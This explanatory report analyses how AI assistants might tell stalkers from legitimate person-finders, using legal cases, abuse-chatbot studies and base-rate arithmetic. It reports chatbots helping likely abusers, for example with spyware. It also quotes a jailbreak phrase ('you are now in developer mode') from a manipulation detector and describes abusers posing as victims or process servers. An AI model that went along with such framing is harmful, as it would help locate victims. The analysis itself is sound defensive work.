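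Heir searchers have a reason to be secretive. Many work for a share of the inheritance, and an heir who learned which estate was involved could claim it directly and pay them nothing. They may therefore ask an assistant for a letter that promises good news without naming the person who died or the sum. Fraudsters write similar letters, so heirs have good reason to be wary. But even if the letter were fraudulent, a detector would be wrong to flag it as stalking.

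These searches are less worrying in one respect than searches for estranged relatives, because Pike's nieces and nephews have probably never heard of the searcher or refused contact. But some may have cut themselves off from the family, and a complete family tree would be useful to a relative they were avoiding. That relative could pose as an heir searcher, or could be another heir who is entitled to know who else will share the money.

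### Witnesses, former employees and people about to be named

Journalists look for witnesses, people with relevant knowledge, and people they are about to accuse. After a warehouse fire, a reporter may identify who posted a video of it, work out from the view which building it was filmed from, and try to reach the residents. For a story about safety at the company, the reporter may look for employees who left in the past two years, because current employees have more to lose by talking. The reporter can use professional networking sites to see who worked there and when, but then needs a private number or address because the employer may monitor a work account.

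AI tools already make the early part of such a search easier. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tested four tools on 119 queries about recruiting, sales, influencers and experts, including requests to list all the research scientists at an organisation. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, scored 46.0 out of 100. Lessie, a specialised product, scored 65.2, but its team co-wrote the benchmark. Tools earned points for returning contact details and enough information for the user to act on. The benchmark didn't test journalism, and many of its queries were for anyone who fits a professional description, whereas a reporter often needs one particular person who may not want to talk.

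Reporters also have to find the people they intend to criticise. Under the British broadcasting regulator's code, people facing significant allegations should normally get a timely opportunity to respond. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists tells its members in its ethics code to seek such people out diligently for a response. A reporter who has only a disconnected phone number may look for a home address or a relative so that the accused person can correct a mistake before publication.

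A reporter may not want the person being investigated to learn of the story too early, because that person could destroy documents or put pressure on witnesses. So the reporter may spend weeks secretly learning where the person lives and whom they see, and then turn up at their door. In a transcript, this would look very much like surveillance, and some of it may be. A good cause does not make every method acceptable. The British newspaper industry's code bars journalists from continuing to question or pursue people who have asked them to stop, but allows exceptions in the public interest.

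Nobody needs a licence to be a journalist in the United States or Britain. A freelancer or student can do serious reporting without an employer to vouch for them, and someone with a grudge can start a newsletter and claim to be a journalist. Someone looking for a defendant or debtor can point to a court case or an account, but a reporter may have nothing to show until the story is written, and may have promised a source not to describe it.

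### Which purposes open a driver's record?

American driver records contain names, addresses and photographs, and the law sorts the people who ask for them by purpose. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act, passed in 1994 and now part of the U.S. Code, forbids state motor vehicle departments to release personal information unless the request fits one of its permitted uses. There are fourteen of them, many of which concern insurance, tolls, towing and vehicle safety. The searchers in this and the previous section fare very differently:

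| Who is asking | What the Act allows |
|---|---|
| Process server or litigant | Use in a court case, including service of papers and investigation before a lawsuit |
| Debt collector acting for a business | Correcting details that the debtor gave the business, in order to recover the debt |
| Licensed private investigator | Any purpose that the Act already permits, but no others |
| Heir searcher | No entry of its own, though a pending estate case may count as a court proceeding |
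| Journalist | No entry of its own |
| Old friend or birth relative | No entry of its own |

Anyone can get a record with the driver's written consent, but this is little use to someone who can't find the driver. The Act allows but doesn't require states to mail the request to the driver and explain that they will release nothing unless the driver agrees. An old friend could then make contact without learning the address first.

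The Act has safeguards beyond the clerk's judgment of the request. Lying to get a record is unlawful, and most recipients who pass the information on must record who received it and why, and keep that record for five years. People can sue if someone illegally releases or uses their information, as the privacy group EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* explains. By contrast, a user who tells an assistant "I'm a process server" normally signs nothing and faces no audit.

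Britain uses a broader test. Its vehicle agency may give a registered keeper's details to anyone who can show "reasonable cause" for wanting them, so an official judges the explanation instead of matching it to a list of uses. Britain's data protection law, inherited from the EU, also requires organisations that rely on a "legitimate interest" in personal information to weigh that interest against those of the person concerned. Judging each explanation could help a searcher whose good reason is not on a list, but it gives more weight to the applicant's account, which may be false.

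An assistant that asks why the user wants an address is closer to the British official than to the American clerk, though it usually sees no documents. If it followed the American list strictly, it would help process servers but turn away journalists and old friends, however harmless. That rule would be too broad, because the list governs only one kind of official record and the Act doesn't forbid people to look for someone by other means.

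### Amy Boyer and the duty of a seller

In July 1999, Liam Youens ordered Amy Boyer's date of birth from Docusearch, an online information broker. Both lived in New Hampshire. The state's Supreme Court described what he bought over the next six weeks in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003).

| Date in 1999 | What Youens ordered | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Date of birth | $20 | Birth dates of several other women named Amy Boyer |
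| 30 July | Social security number | $45 | Delivered on 2 August |
| 3 August | Workplace | $109 | Search failed; fee refunded |
| 20 August | Workplace, second attempt | $109 | Address delivered on 8 September |
| 6 September | Search by social security number | $30 | Home address delivered the next day |

Docusearch learned where Boyer worked through a subcontractor, Michele Gambino, who telephoned Boyer and lied about who she was and why she was calling. The searches cost Youens $204 after the refund. On 15 October, he drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and then killed himself.

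Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued Docusearch on behalf of her daughter's estate. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire referred important questions of state law to the state's highest court. That court said private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from crime unless their own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of it. It observed that stalkers sometimes use investigators to find their victims and that thieves can use a social security number to steal an identity. It concluded that both risks are foreseeable, so an investigator or information broker must take reasonable care when disclosing someone's personal information to a client. The court thought this especially true when the seller doesn't know the client or the client's purpose, as in this case.

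The court was answering questions of law rather than trying the case, so it did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless or had to pay damages. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling in *The Amy Boyer Case* as holding that such sellers "can be liable". The court also rejected part of the estate's case, holding that Boyer could have no claim for intrusion on her privacy over her workplace address if the public could readily see where she worked. But it held that people whom an investigator deceives by telephone can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The New Hampshire Supreme Court (2014) later cited *Remsburg* among the limited exceptions to the rule that people need not protect others from crime.

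The duty applies even if nothing in the orders is suspicious. A creditor might have placed the same orders in the same sequence, including one for the workplace of someone whose home address he already had. Youens had supplied Boyer's home address on the second day to improve the search for her date of birth. He also gave his own name and paid by credit card. Docusearch telephoned him at least once, but its co-owner later couldn't remember why and guessed it was to verify the order.

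Asking him about his purpose might not have stopped him. He could have claimed to be serving court papers, and the threat of punishment for lying might not have deterred a man who was prepared to die. After the killings, police learned that he ran a website that referred to stalking and killing Boyer. A broker who looked into its client might have found the site, but the court didn't say how easy it was to find. The court also left open what reasonable care requires. A broker might ask about the client's purpose, check a professional's credentials or decline to sell certain details. The ruling doesn't require brokers to treat every client as a stalker, and a broker that did so would turn away process servers and creditors with lawful claims.

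The ruling concerns investigators and brokers who sell information, and it doesn't settle what an AI company owes to the person sought. But an assistant could easily get a request from someone in Gambino's position. She was doing paid work for an established business, never had any contact with Youens and did not know why he wanted the address. She could have asked an assistant where Boyer worked and truthfully said that she was a subcontractor for a licensed investigator.

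## Why would a survivor of abuse look for the abuser?

A woman who has left a violent husband may need to know where he lives, where he works and when he is there. A court can order him to stay away from her, but the order has little force until someone hands him the papers, and that person has to find him first. She may also want to know whether he is out of jail or has moved to her part of town. In a transcript, these are questions about a former partner who doesn't know she is asking, which is probably the pattern most likely to be flagged as stalking.

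### Getting a protection order to the abuser

A protection order, or restraining order, forbids someone to approach or contact another person. California Courts' *Sheriff serves your Request for a Restraining Order* explains that a judge can grant a long-term order, lasting up to five years, only after someone has served the papers on the abuser. Until then, the survivor can have only a temporary order, which lasts a few weeks. WomensLaw's *Step 4*, part of a legal guide for survivors, warns that even the temporary order cannot be enforced until the abuser receives it.

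Like any other party to a case, the survivor can't serve the papers herself, so she has to tell someone else where to find the abuser. A California sheriff will serve them for free if she fills in the same Judicial Council of California form that other litigants use, giving an address or other location and the hours when the abuser will be there. WomensLaw's *Step 3* suggests giving the sheriff a picture of him and anything else that might help locate him.

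Washington State asks for much more. Washington Courts' *Law Enforcement and Confidential Information* (2026), a mandatory form, has spaces for the abuser's nicknames, past and present addresses, social media accounts, employer and work hours, and for the make, colour, year and number plate of his car. The survivor is also asked to state whether he keeps weapons at home, in the car or on his person, and whether he knows that she is seeking the order. He may not see the completed form unless a court allows it. If a survivor filled it in with an assistant's help, her answers would look like a stalker's file on a target.

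The survivor may write "unknown" in any space on the form, so it doesn't require her to investigate. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.105.150* (2023) requires the abuser's e-mail address and user names only "if known or available". But the form warns that officers can't serve or enforce an order if they can't identify the person. In Minnesota, according to WomensLaw, a judge deciding whether to allow service by mail or publication should consider the efforts made to locate the abuser. The survivor may also be in a hurry. King County's *Protection order filing and service guidance* sets the deadline for service in the Seattle area at five court days before the hearing, which is usually a full week.

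### Is he out, and is he nearby?

A man named Harris murdered Mary Byron on her 21st birthday. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *When Victims Have a Right to Know*, she had no warning of his release from custody because manual notification had failed. Her family's campaign led to VINE, an automated system that notifies people when a prisoner's custody status changes. *Stay Safe*, an article for survivors, reports that VINE started in 1996 and has spread to 48 states.

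VINE, a victim notification system, makes some searches unnecessary. King County's *VINE victim notification* offers an alert by phone or e-mail if a prisoner is released, transferred or escapes. But *Washington Victim Information & Notification Everyday (WA VINE)*, from the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, says the system gives no advance notice of a release and that nobody should depend on it alone. A survivor who gets an alert learns that her abuser has left the jail, but she may still need to find out where he went.

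A survivor might ask an assistant for her abuser's new address, employer and shifts. She could then choose a supermarket he doesn't use and a route to school that doesn't pass his house. If they have a child, she might also want to find a handover place far from both homes, or to know who else lives where the child will be staying. These reasons are plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many survivors search for these reasons. A detector would have trouble recognising them because a survivor needs the same information to avoid someone as a stalker needs to find them.

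Survivors also have reason to search for themselves. A woman who has moved in secret may ask an assistant to find every page that links her name to an address, so that she can have the address removed. She will look like someone hunting her unless she says that the name is her own, and even then the assistant can't be sure, because her former husband could claim the same thing.

### Four chatbots and 193 questions about abuse

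The most relevant study of how chatbots treat survivors is *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026). It concerns abuse through phones, shared accounts, trackers and similar technology, rather than searches for an abuser's address. The researchers collected 1,183 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and kept 385 that involved an intimate partner and sought technical help with such abuse. They then sampled 193 of these, covering 17 types of abuse and 28 means of committing it. They classed 139 as non-adversarial and 54 as potentially adversarial, meaning the person asking might be an abuser.

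They put the questions to four chatbots. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were general-purpose models. Ruth and Aimee were specialised services for people facing partner abuse, built on Claude and GPT respectively. Experts checked each answer against guidance from organisations that support survivors, or against technical documentation where necessary. They rated 268 answers in total, covering all 139 non-adversarial questions for GPT-4o and 43 for each of the other three chatbots.

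All four chatbots attempted every question, but the experts rated 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe to some degree. In 21 answers, a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on the phone. Many of the safety failures were missing warnings. The experts noted 80 times that an answer should have warned that a change, such as the abuser suddenly losing access to an account, might provoke him. They didn't find the specialised chatbots better overall than the general ones.

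The 86% figure is based on a strict standard, under which an answer could fail by leaving out one useful step. It is also weighted towards GPT-4o, which supplied just over half of the answers.

The researchers then asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to each rate five answers on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. They usually felt at least somewhat confident, for example about 72% of Ruth's answers and more than 87% of Claude's and Aimee's. Aimee's answers received the highest average confidence rating, although the experts had judged 74% of them unsafe, the largest share for any chatbot. So survivors' confidence in an answer seems to be a poor guide to its safety. Participants mentioned fear of escalation 72 times in their comments. One woman doubted that she could get her own phone plan, because her spouse paid the bills and would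 want to know why.

This study provides little evidence about false positives on person-finding requests. Every chatbot attempted every question, but most questions were about being watched or harassed, and a survivor who asks where her former husband now lives may get a different response. The models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, and both companies have released several generations since. Each test was a single question and answer, so the tests don't measure what happens when suspicion builds up over a conversation. The researchers also told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim of abuse, which real survivors may not say.

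### When a likely abuser asks

The adversarial questions bear more directly on detection. In one example that Prakash and colleagues quote, someone wants spyware that works properly on a recent iPhone. They report that all four chatbots could assist perpetrators, and that Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the adversarial questions.

That fraction probably rests on only six questions. The researchers examined 49 of Ruth's answers and 49 of Aimee's by hand, and 43 of the 49 questions were non-adversarial. That leaves six adversarial questions, two-thirds of which is four. The paper doesn't state the denominator, so the fraction could refer to all 54 adversarial questions, but six fits the procedure better. Four out of six gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96%. The finding is good evidence that the specialised chatbots sometimes helped likely abusers, but not good evidence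 of how often they did.

The four chatbots also received different introductions. The one for GPT-4o and Claude included the sentence "I am an intimate partner abuse victim", which was missing from the ones for Ruth and Aimee. Those said that the user was an adult and currently safe, and asked for guidance without further questions. Ruth's added that all questions concerned the user's own devices. Someone planning to spy on a partner's phone might falsely give the same assurance.

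The study shows that neither a declared identity nor a specialised service reliably kept likely abusers from getting help. The two-thirds figure doesn't show that claiming to be a victim gets people harmful help, because the users of Ruth and Aimee made no such claim. A service designed for survivors may treat every visitor as one, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't ask GPT-4o or Claude the same adversarial questions without the introduction, so the claim's effect is unknown.

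Emma Pickering of Refuge warned that an abuser can fool an assistant that believes everyone who claims to be a survivor. But ignoring the claim would also be a mistake, because many of the people who make it are telling the truth, and some have no other way to explain why they need an address.

### Abusers who present themselves as victims

Abusers claimed to be victims long before chatbots existed. In one form of this, which researchers call DARVO ("deny, attack, reverse victim and offender"), perpetrators deny what they did, attack the victim's credibility and argue that they are the real victims (*The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies*, 2023). Hester (2012), writing about domestic violence and the police, notes that men who report themselves as victims may be the primary aggressors and may play down their own violence. Some abusers call the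 police themselves, according to *Help Police Determine Who Is the Primary Aggressor*, an article for survivors.

Police officers sometimes mistake the victim for the abuser even after meeting both people. Strangling may leave no visible injury, while a victim who scratches her attacker in self-defence leaves visible marks. In the Australian state of Victoria, police estimated that they misidentified about 12% of the women named as aggressors in reports of violence between partners. The figure comes from the Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor's *Misidentification is a significant issue that has enormous consequences for the victim*, which cautions that the exact prevalence is unknown. The estimate doesn't apply to chatbots, but a detector has a harder task than those officers because it has only one side of the story.

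The Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor also describes Caroline, whose husband Felix abused her. Before she could leave, he took the children, went to the police station and applied for a protection order against her. He also told child protection staff that she was the problem. At the time of the report, he still had custody. If Caroline had fled to a secret address, Felix could have asked an assistant where she lived, with the official-sounding reason that someone had to serve her the papers. A real case number therefore wouldn't show which party is the abuser.

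The Monitor's stakeholders pointed out that online information on family violence helps survivors but also gives perpetrators "a script". They wanted the people who work with families to get better at recognising manipulation, and didn't conclude that anyone should restrict the information. An assistant faces the same choice when it explains how protection orders work, since survivors and abusers can both learn from the answer what a credible request sounds like.

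### Survivors who seem angry, secretive or fixated

Survivors often do not behave as people expect victims to. The Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor heard that those who appear agitated or uncooperative are less likely to be seen as needing protection, though agitation is a normal response to long abuse. Victoria Police also link a person's emotional state to misidentification. This evidence is about in-person meetings, but a message such as "I need to know where that bastard lives" could easily mislead a detector in the same way.

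Secrecy is often good safety practice. The most common safety failure that Prakash and colleagues recorded, with 88 instances, was the lack of a warning not to alert the abuser while collecting evidence. The recommended strategies include new e-mail or social media accounts and a spare phone. So a survivor who asks how to look at her former husband's profile without his noticing may be following expert advice.

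The evidence on fixation is thinner. Amy, another woman in the Monitor's report, called the police after her husband Dan assaulted her. She didn't mention the assault because she was afraid of aggravating him, and the officers took his word and issued a safety notice against her. Since then she has been hypervigilant, or constantly alert to danger. Someone in that state might check every evening whether a former husband has moved or changed jobs, and a detector that counts repeated searches would count these. The report doesn't say that Amy did this, and one case can't show how common it is.

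Some survivors also avoid the police. *Assessing men who present as victims of family violence*, from a 2012 No to Violence workshop, lists worry that police or courts might make things worse as one sign of a genuine victim. An assistant might wrongly take a survivor's fear of involving the police as a sign that they have something to hide.

### When can someone else do the locating?

A survivor is usually better off letting someone else find the abuser if she can, because she avoids the risk that he will notice her search and doesn't have to go near him. The National Sheriffs' Association's checklist tells officers to verify the abuser's address, notify the survivor confidentially once they have served him with the protection order, and connect her with a local advocate, who can help with shelter and safety planning. The Town of Dewey-Humboldt's *Order of Protection Information Sheet* says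 that in Arizona the police or a constable serve the order for free "as soon as they can find the defendant". Michigan Legal Help's *Serving Your Personal Protection Order* says that an advocate may help the survivor decide how to have the papers served.

Sometimes the home address isn't needed. WashingtonLawHelp's *Serve papers in a protection order case* explains that when officers must first try to serve an order in person, the judge must allow electronic service after two failed attempts. An e-mail address or a social media account may then be enough. Someone still has to serve the abuser in person if he is in jail or prison, but then the survivor at least knows where he is.

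VINE is better than an assistant's search for checking whether an abuser is in custody, because the search may find an old news report and miss a release from the night before. NNEDV, an American network of organisations against domestic violence, says a local programme can help with safety planning before the abuser is released.

Official help has gaps. California's sheriffs can't serve court papers without a location and may take a couple of weeks to make a first attempt, while a private process server charges a fee. In June 2026, WASPC listed VINE's protection-order information for Washington as "currently offline". Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that help survivors with technology abuse. Many survivors look online instead. In *The Web of Abuse* (Almansoori, Islam and colleagues, 2024), 45% of the 63 survivors surveyed had used online resources.

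Some survivors have learned not to ask the police for help, even when it is available. Amy had called the police many times to calm Dan down, but one night they believed him and took her from her home in the back of a police vehicle. The Monitor warns that survivors misidentified as abusers are less likely to seek help from the police or other services again. An assistant that tells a survivor like Amy to ask the police for the address may be sending her back to people who once treated her as the abuser.

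## How does the rarity of stalking affect the share of alarms that are right?

Adoptees, process servers, creditors and survivors all send messages that a stalker might send, and together they probably far outnumber stalkers. Even if a detector wrongly flags only a small share of them, its false alarms can outnumber the stalkers it catches. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, therefore depends both on how good the detector is and on how common stalking is among the conversations it examines.

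### Counting 100,000 conversations

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 person-finding conversations, of which 100 involve stalking, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Its detector flags about 91% of the stalking conversations and 1.2% of the legitimate ones. It therefore raises 91 correct alarms and about 1,200 false ones from the 99,900 legitimate conversations, so only about 7% of its alarms are right.

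Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working out how probable something is given new evidence, leads to the same answer for any base rate. Call the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b. A share b of all conversations are stalking and the detector flags a share s of those, so correct alarms make up s·b of all conversations. The legitimate share is 1 − b, and the detector flags a share f of it, so false alarms make up f·(1 − b). Precision is the correct alarms divided by all the alarms:

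precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator. In the example above, catching every stalker would raise precision only from 7% to 7.7%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 13%.

### Borrowed error rates

The error rates in this example come from a real detector of attempts to manipulate a language model, not of stalking. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes the detector, a filter that sits between an app and the model and looks for manipulation spread over several messages. It matches fixed phrases such as "you are now in developer mode" and adds up the matches. It caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and raised 121 false alarms in 10,066 benign conversations (1.2%). The table applies those two rates to 100,000 conversations at different base rates.

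| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (the test's own mix) | 5,012 | 1,136 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 908 | 1,190 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 1,201 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,202 | 0.75% |

The detector is the same in every row. The 82% figure holds only where about one conversation in eighteen is an attack, a proportion the researcher set by choosing how many attacks to put in the test. Corll nevertheless takes the figure as evidence that the phrase list is specific enough for production use.

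These rates are useful only for arithmetic. Nearly all the attacks were artificial, assembled from sentences in a collection of adversarial prompts. The benign conversations were mostly real ChatGPT conversations, but Corll kept only those in which every turn was marked non-toxic. The false alarms came from things like role-play and creative writing, which have little in common with looking for a birth mother. The detector caught nothing in two further datasets, in which users worked towards harm gradually or by social engineering, in innocuous language. A stalker who asks for a married name and then a workplace also uses innocuous language, so this detector would probably miss almost every stalker.

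### How low would the false-positive rate have to be?

The formula can also give the false-positive rate needed for a chosen share of alarms to be right. With 90% sensitivity and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, half of a detector's alarms are right if its false-positive rate is about 0.09%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,100 legitimate conversations. That is about one-thirteenth the rate of Corll's detector. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the rate must be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

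Showing that a detector meets such a standard takes a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms in n legitimate conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, two detectors flagged none of about 1,000 ordinary chats. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would make precision only 23% at 90% sensitivity and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.09% would take about 3,300 legitimate person-finding conversations without a false alarm, and these would have to include the hard benign cases in realistic proportions.

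### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

This argument became well known in computer security before chatbots became a concern. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied it to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He credited the approach to earlier work by Matthews and introduced it with a medical example. In the example, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

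He then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share would fall to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent in many fields, about 2% of alarms would be right even if the detector caught every intrusion.

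Axelsson was mainly worried about the person responding to the alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. A security officer who had learned to ignore alarms would also ignore the real ones. The same could happen to staff who review an AI company's flagged accounts, if 93 of every 100 flags turn out to be false. An assistant that refuses automatically keeps acting on its alarms however many are false, so every false alarm leads to the refusal of a legitimate request.

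He compared his requirement with published tests. Every detector that looked for unusual behaviour had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high. Some of the other systems came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted how well their results would carry over to real networks. He also called his starting probabilities subjective and wrote that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could. His argument therefore doesn't show that the requirement is impossible to meet. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument more than twenty years later and called for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as correct detections.

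### How common is stalking?

Surveys show that stalking is common among people, but it could still be rare among person-finding requests. In England and Wales, 3.9% of people aged 16 and over, about 1.9 million, experienced stalking in the year to March 2026, according to ONS, the UK's statistics office. The estimate for the previous year, in ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), was 2.9%, or about 1.4 million. The difference may not be a real rise. News Anyway's *ONS puts adults hit by domestic abuse, sexual victimisation or stalking* (2026) reports that earlier surveys asked different questions about non-domestic stalking, which is one reason ONS had to adjust its combined measure of abuse before comparing years.

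About 1 in 5 women and 1 in 10 men in the United States have been stalked at some point in their lives, according to CDC's *About Stalking*. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025) lists the exact figures as 22.5% and 9.7%, from the 2023/2024 round of CDC's national survey. Lifetime figures are a poor guide to how many people are stalking someone now, because they include victims whose stalking ended decades ago.

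American estimates of how many people are stalked in a single year differ widely. In the 2016/2017 round of the same survey, 6.9% of women and 4.1% of men, about 13.4 million people in total, reported stalking in the previous twelve months, according to VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*. The Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed people aged 16 and over in late 2019 and put the twelve-month figure at 1.3%, or 3.4 million people, as reported in Crime in America's *Everything You Wanted To Know About Stalking*. The surveys were only about three years apart, so most of this fourfold gap probably comes from differences in method and definition.

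Both high and low estimates have weaknesses. According to CDC's *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions*, shame or fear of the perpetrator keeps some victims from answering truthfully, which makes the survey's figures too low. CDC significantly revised the questionnaire and data collection for 2023/2024, so the fall in lifetime figures since 2016/2017, when 31.2% of women reported stalking, may not mean that stalking has declined. Only 16.5% of the people sampled took part in the 2023/2024 round (CDC, 2025), and people who agree to answer questions about violence may differ from those who don't.

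Official records give much smaller numbers than the survey. In the year to March 2026, police in England and Wales recorded 143,704 stalking offences, about one for every thirteen victims in the survey. Prosecutors charged 8,561 over the same period, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalking charges reach record high*. An estimate of how common stalking is would therefore be about 220 times lower if it were based on charges instead of the survey. These ratios are rough because an offence and its charge can fall in different years.

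### Why victims can't be converted into requests

The base rate is the share of person-finding conversations in which the requester is stalking someone. The 3.9% figure is the share of people who had been stalked within a year. Using it as the base rate would make the borrowed detector look quite good, with a precision of about 75%. But converting 3.9% into the base rate requires knowing how many stalkers each victim has, how many of those stalkers ask an assistant, how often they ask, and how many legitimate requests there are.

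None of these is known, but a made-up city can illustrate how much they matter. The city has a million people aged 16 and over, with 39,000 victims and one stalker for each.

| Stalkers' requests in a year | Legitimate requests in a year | Resulting base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stalker in 1,000 asks once: 39 | Half the residents ask twice: 1,000,000 | About 1 in 26,000 |
| 1 stalker in 100 asks five times: 1,950 | A tenth of residents ask twice: 200,000 | About 1 in 100 |
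| 1 stalker in 10 asks twenty times: 78,000 | A twentieth of residents ask once: 50,000 | 61% |

The survey figure is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to rule any of them out, though the last row looks implausible because nearly everyone has somebody they might look up. It is reasonable to assume that stalking is rare among person-finding requests, but that assumption isn't based on a measurement.

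Some considerations suggest a lower base rate. Stalkers are most often current or former partners or acquaintances, according to the CDC, and many probably already know where the victim lives and works, so they don't need to ask an assistant for an address. Others may follow or telephone the victim without using an assistant.

Repeated requests by stalkers raise the base rate of stalking among conversations. Suppose one of 1,000 users who look for someone is a stalker and has forty conversations, while the other 999 users have two each. Almost 2% of the conversations are then stalking, compared with 0.1% of the users. The base rate is therefore about twenty times higher for a detector that scores conversations than for a company that reviews the same users' accounts.

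Stalkers may also prefer certain tools. If one assistant becomes known for giving out addresses, stalkers have a reason to switch to it, which would raise its base rate and lower its competitors'. Once stalkers learn that an assistant uses a detector to challenge them, some will leave, which lowers the base rate, and others will change their wording, which lowers the detector's sensitivity. Both changes reduce precision, so driving stalkers away could make the detector's alarms less reliable.

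A company can't easily work out the base rate from its own alarms either. In the opening example, 1.29% of all conversations trigger an alarm, and almost all of those alarms are false. If the company knows only that its false-positive rate is between 1.0% and 1.4%, the same number of alarms fits any base rate from zero to about 1 in 300. Reading a random sample of conversations would avoid this problem, but a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five stalkers at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A count of five fits any base rate from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 430, even if the readers make no mistakes.

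For now, the base rate of stalking is best treated as a range. As it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the borrowed detector's precision falls from 43% to less than 1%. Anyone who quotes a single precision figure for a stalking detector is assuming a base rate and should state it.

### The base rate depends on who is examined

Even if stalkers are rare among all users, they may be much more common among users who give a particular sign. A sign's likelihood ratio measures how much it helps to identify stalkers, and equals the share of stalkers who give the sign divided by the share of legitimate requesters who do. If half of stalkers give a sign but only 1% of legitimate requesters do, its likelihood ratio is 50. In the 100,000 conversations, 100 of them with stalkers, 50 stalkers and 999 legitimate requesters would give the sign. Stalkers would make up 4.8% of those 1,049 people, compared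 with 0.1% of everyone.

This calculation is easier with odds, which compare stalkers with legitimate requesters instead of with all requesters. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 50 gives odds of 50 to 999, which is again a probability of 4.8%. An alarm is also a sign, and its likelihood ratio is s/f. For the borrowed rates, this ratio is about 76, so the odds become 76 to 999, which again gives 7%.

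Running the detector only on conversations with the sign would probably help less than multiplying the two ratios suggests. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 50 and then by 76 gives almost 4 to 1, or a precision of 79%. This assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to the sign, which is probably false. If the sign is a request for a home address, the detector is likely to react to the same request, so multiplying the ratios counts it twice. Legitimate requesters who give the sign are also the hard benign cases, on whom the detector will make more mistakes than usual. If its false-positive rate among them were 10% instead of 1.2%, precision would be 31%.

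Narrowing the group to people who give the sign also means missing half of the stalkers in this example, because they never give it. Few signs are likely to have a likelihood ratio as high as 50, since so many legitimate searches follow the same steps as stalking.

### Checking after every message

Many detectors score a conversation more than once, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of innocent turns and the checks are independent, about 18% of innocent twenty-turn conversations will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99^20). If 1 in 1,000 twenty-turn conversations involved stalking, about 0.5% of the flagged ones would be real cases, even if the detector caught every stalker. To keep false alarms to 1% of innocent twenty-turn conversations, the detector could flag only about 0.05% of innocent turns, or one in 2,000.

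Repeated checks also give the detector more chances to catch a stalker, but false alarms grow proportionally faster. Suppose each check catches 20% of stalkers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent requesters, a likelihood ratio of 20. After twenty independent checks, the detector has flagged 99% of stalkers and 18% of innocent requesters. The ratio has fallen to about 5.4, so an alarm is much weaker evidence of stalking.

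In practice, the checks aren't independent, because a detector that rescores a conversation after the twelfth message is scoring almost the same text as after the eleventh, and it usually gives the same result. If the result never changed, the false-positive rate would stay at 1% however many times the detector ran. The rate for a whole conversation is probably between 1% and 18%, and only a test on whole conversations can measure it.

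When false alarms depend on the type of search, fewer legitimate requesters are flagged than if each turn were independent, but the alarms can be concentrated on a few people. If 95% of legitimate searches never trigger an alarm and each turn of the other 5% has a 20% chance of triggering one, the average is still 1% per turn. Over twenty turns, about 5% of legitimate requesters are flagged, compared with 18% if turns were independent, but they include nearly everyone in the high-risk group. An adoptee who has to ask about relatives, addresses and secrecy might be in that group every time she comes back, while someone organising a school reunion never triggers an alarm.

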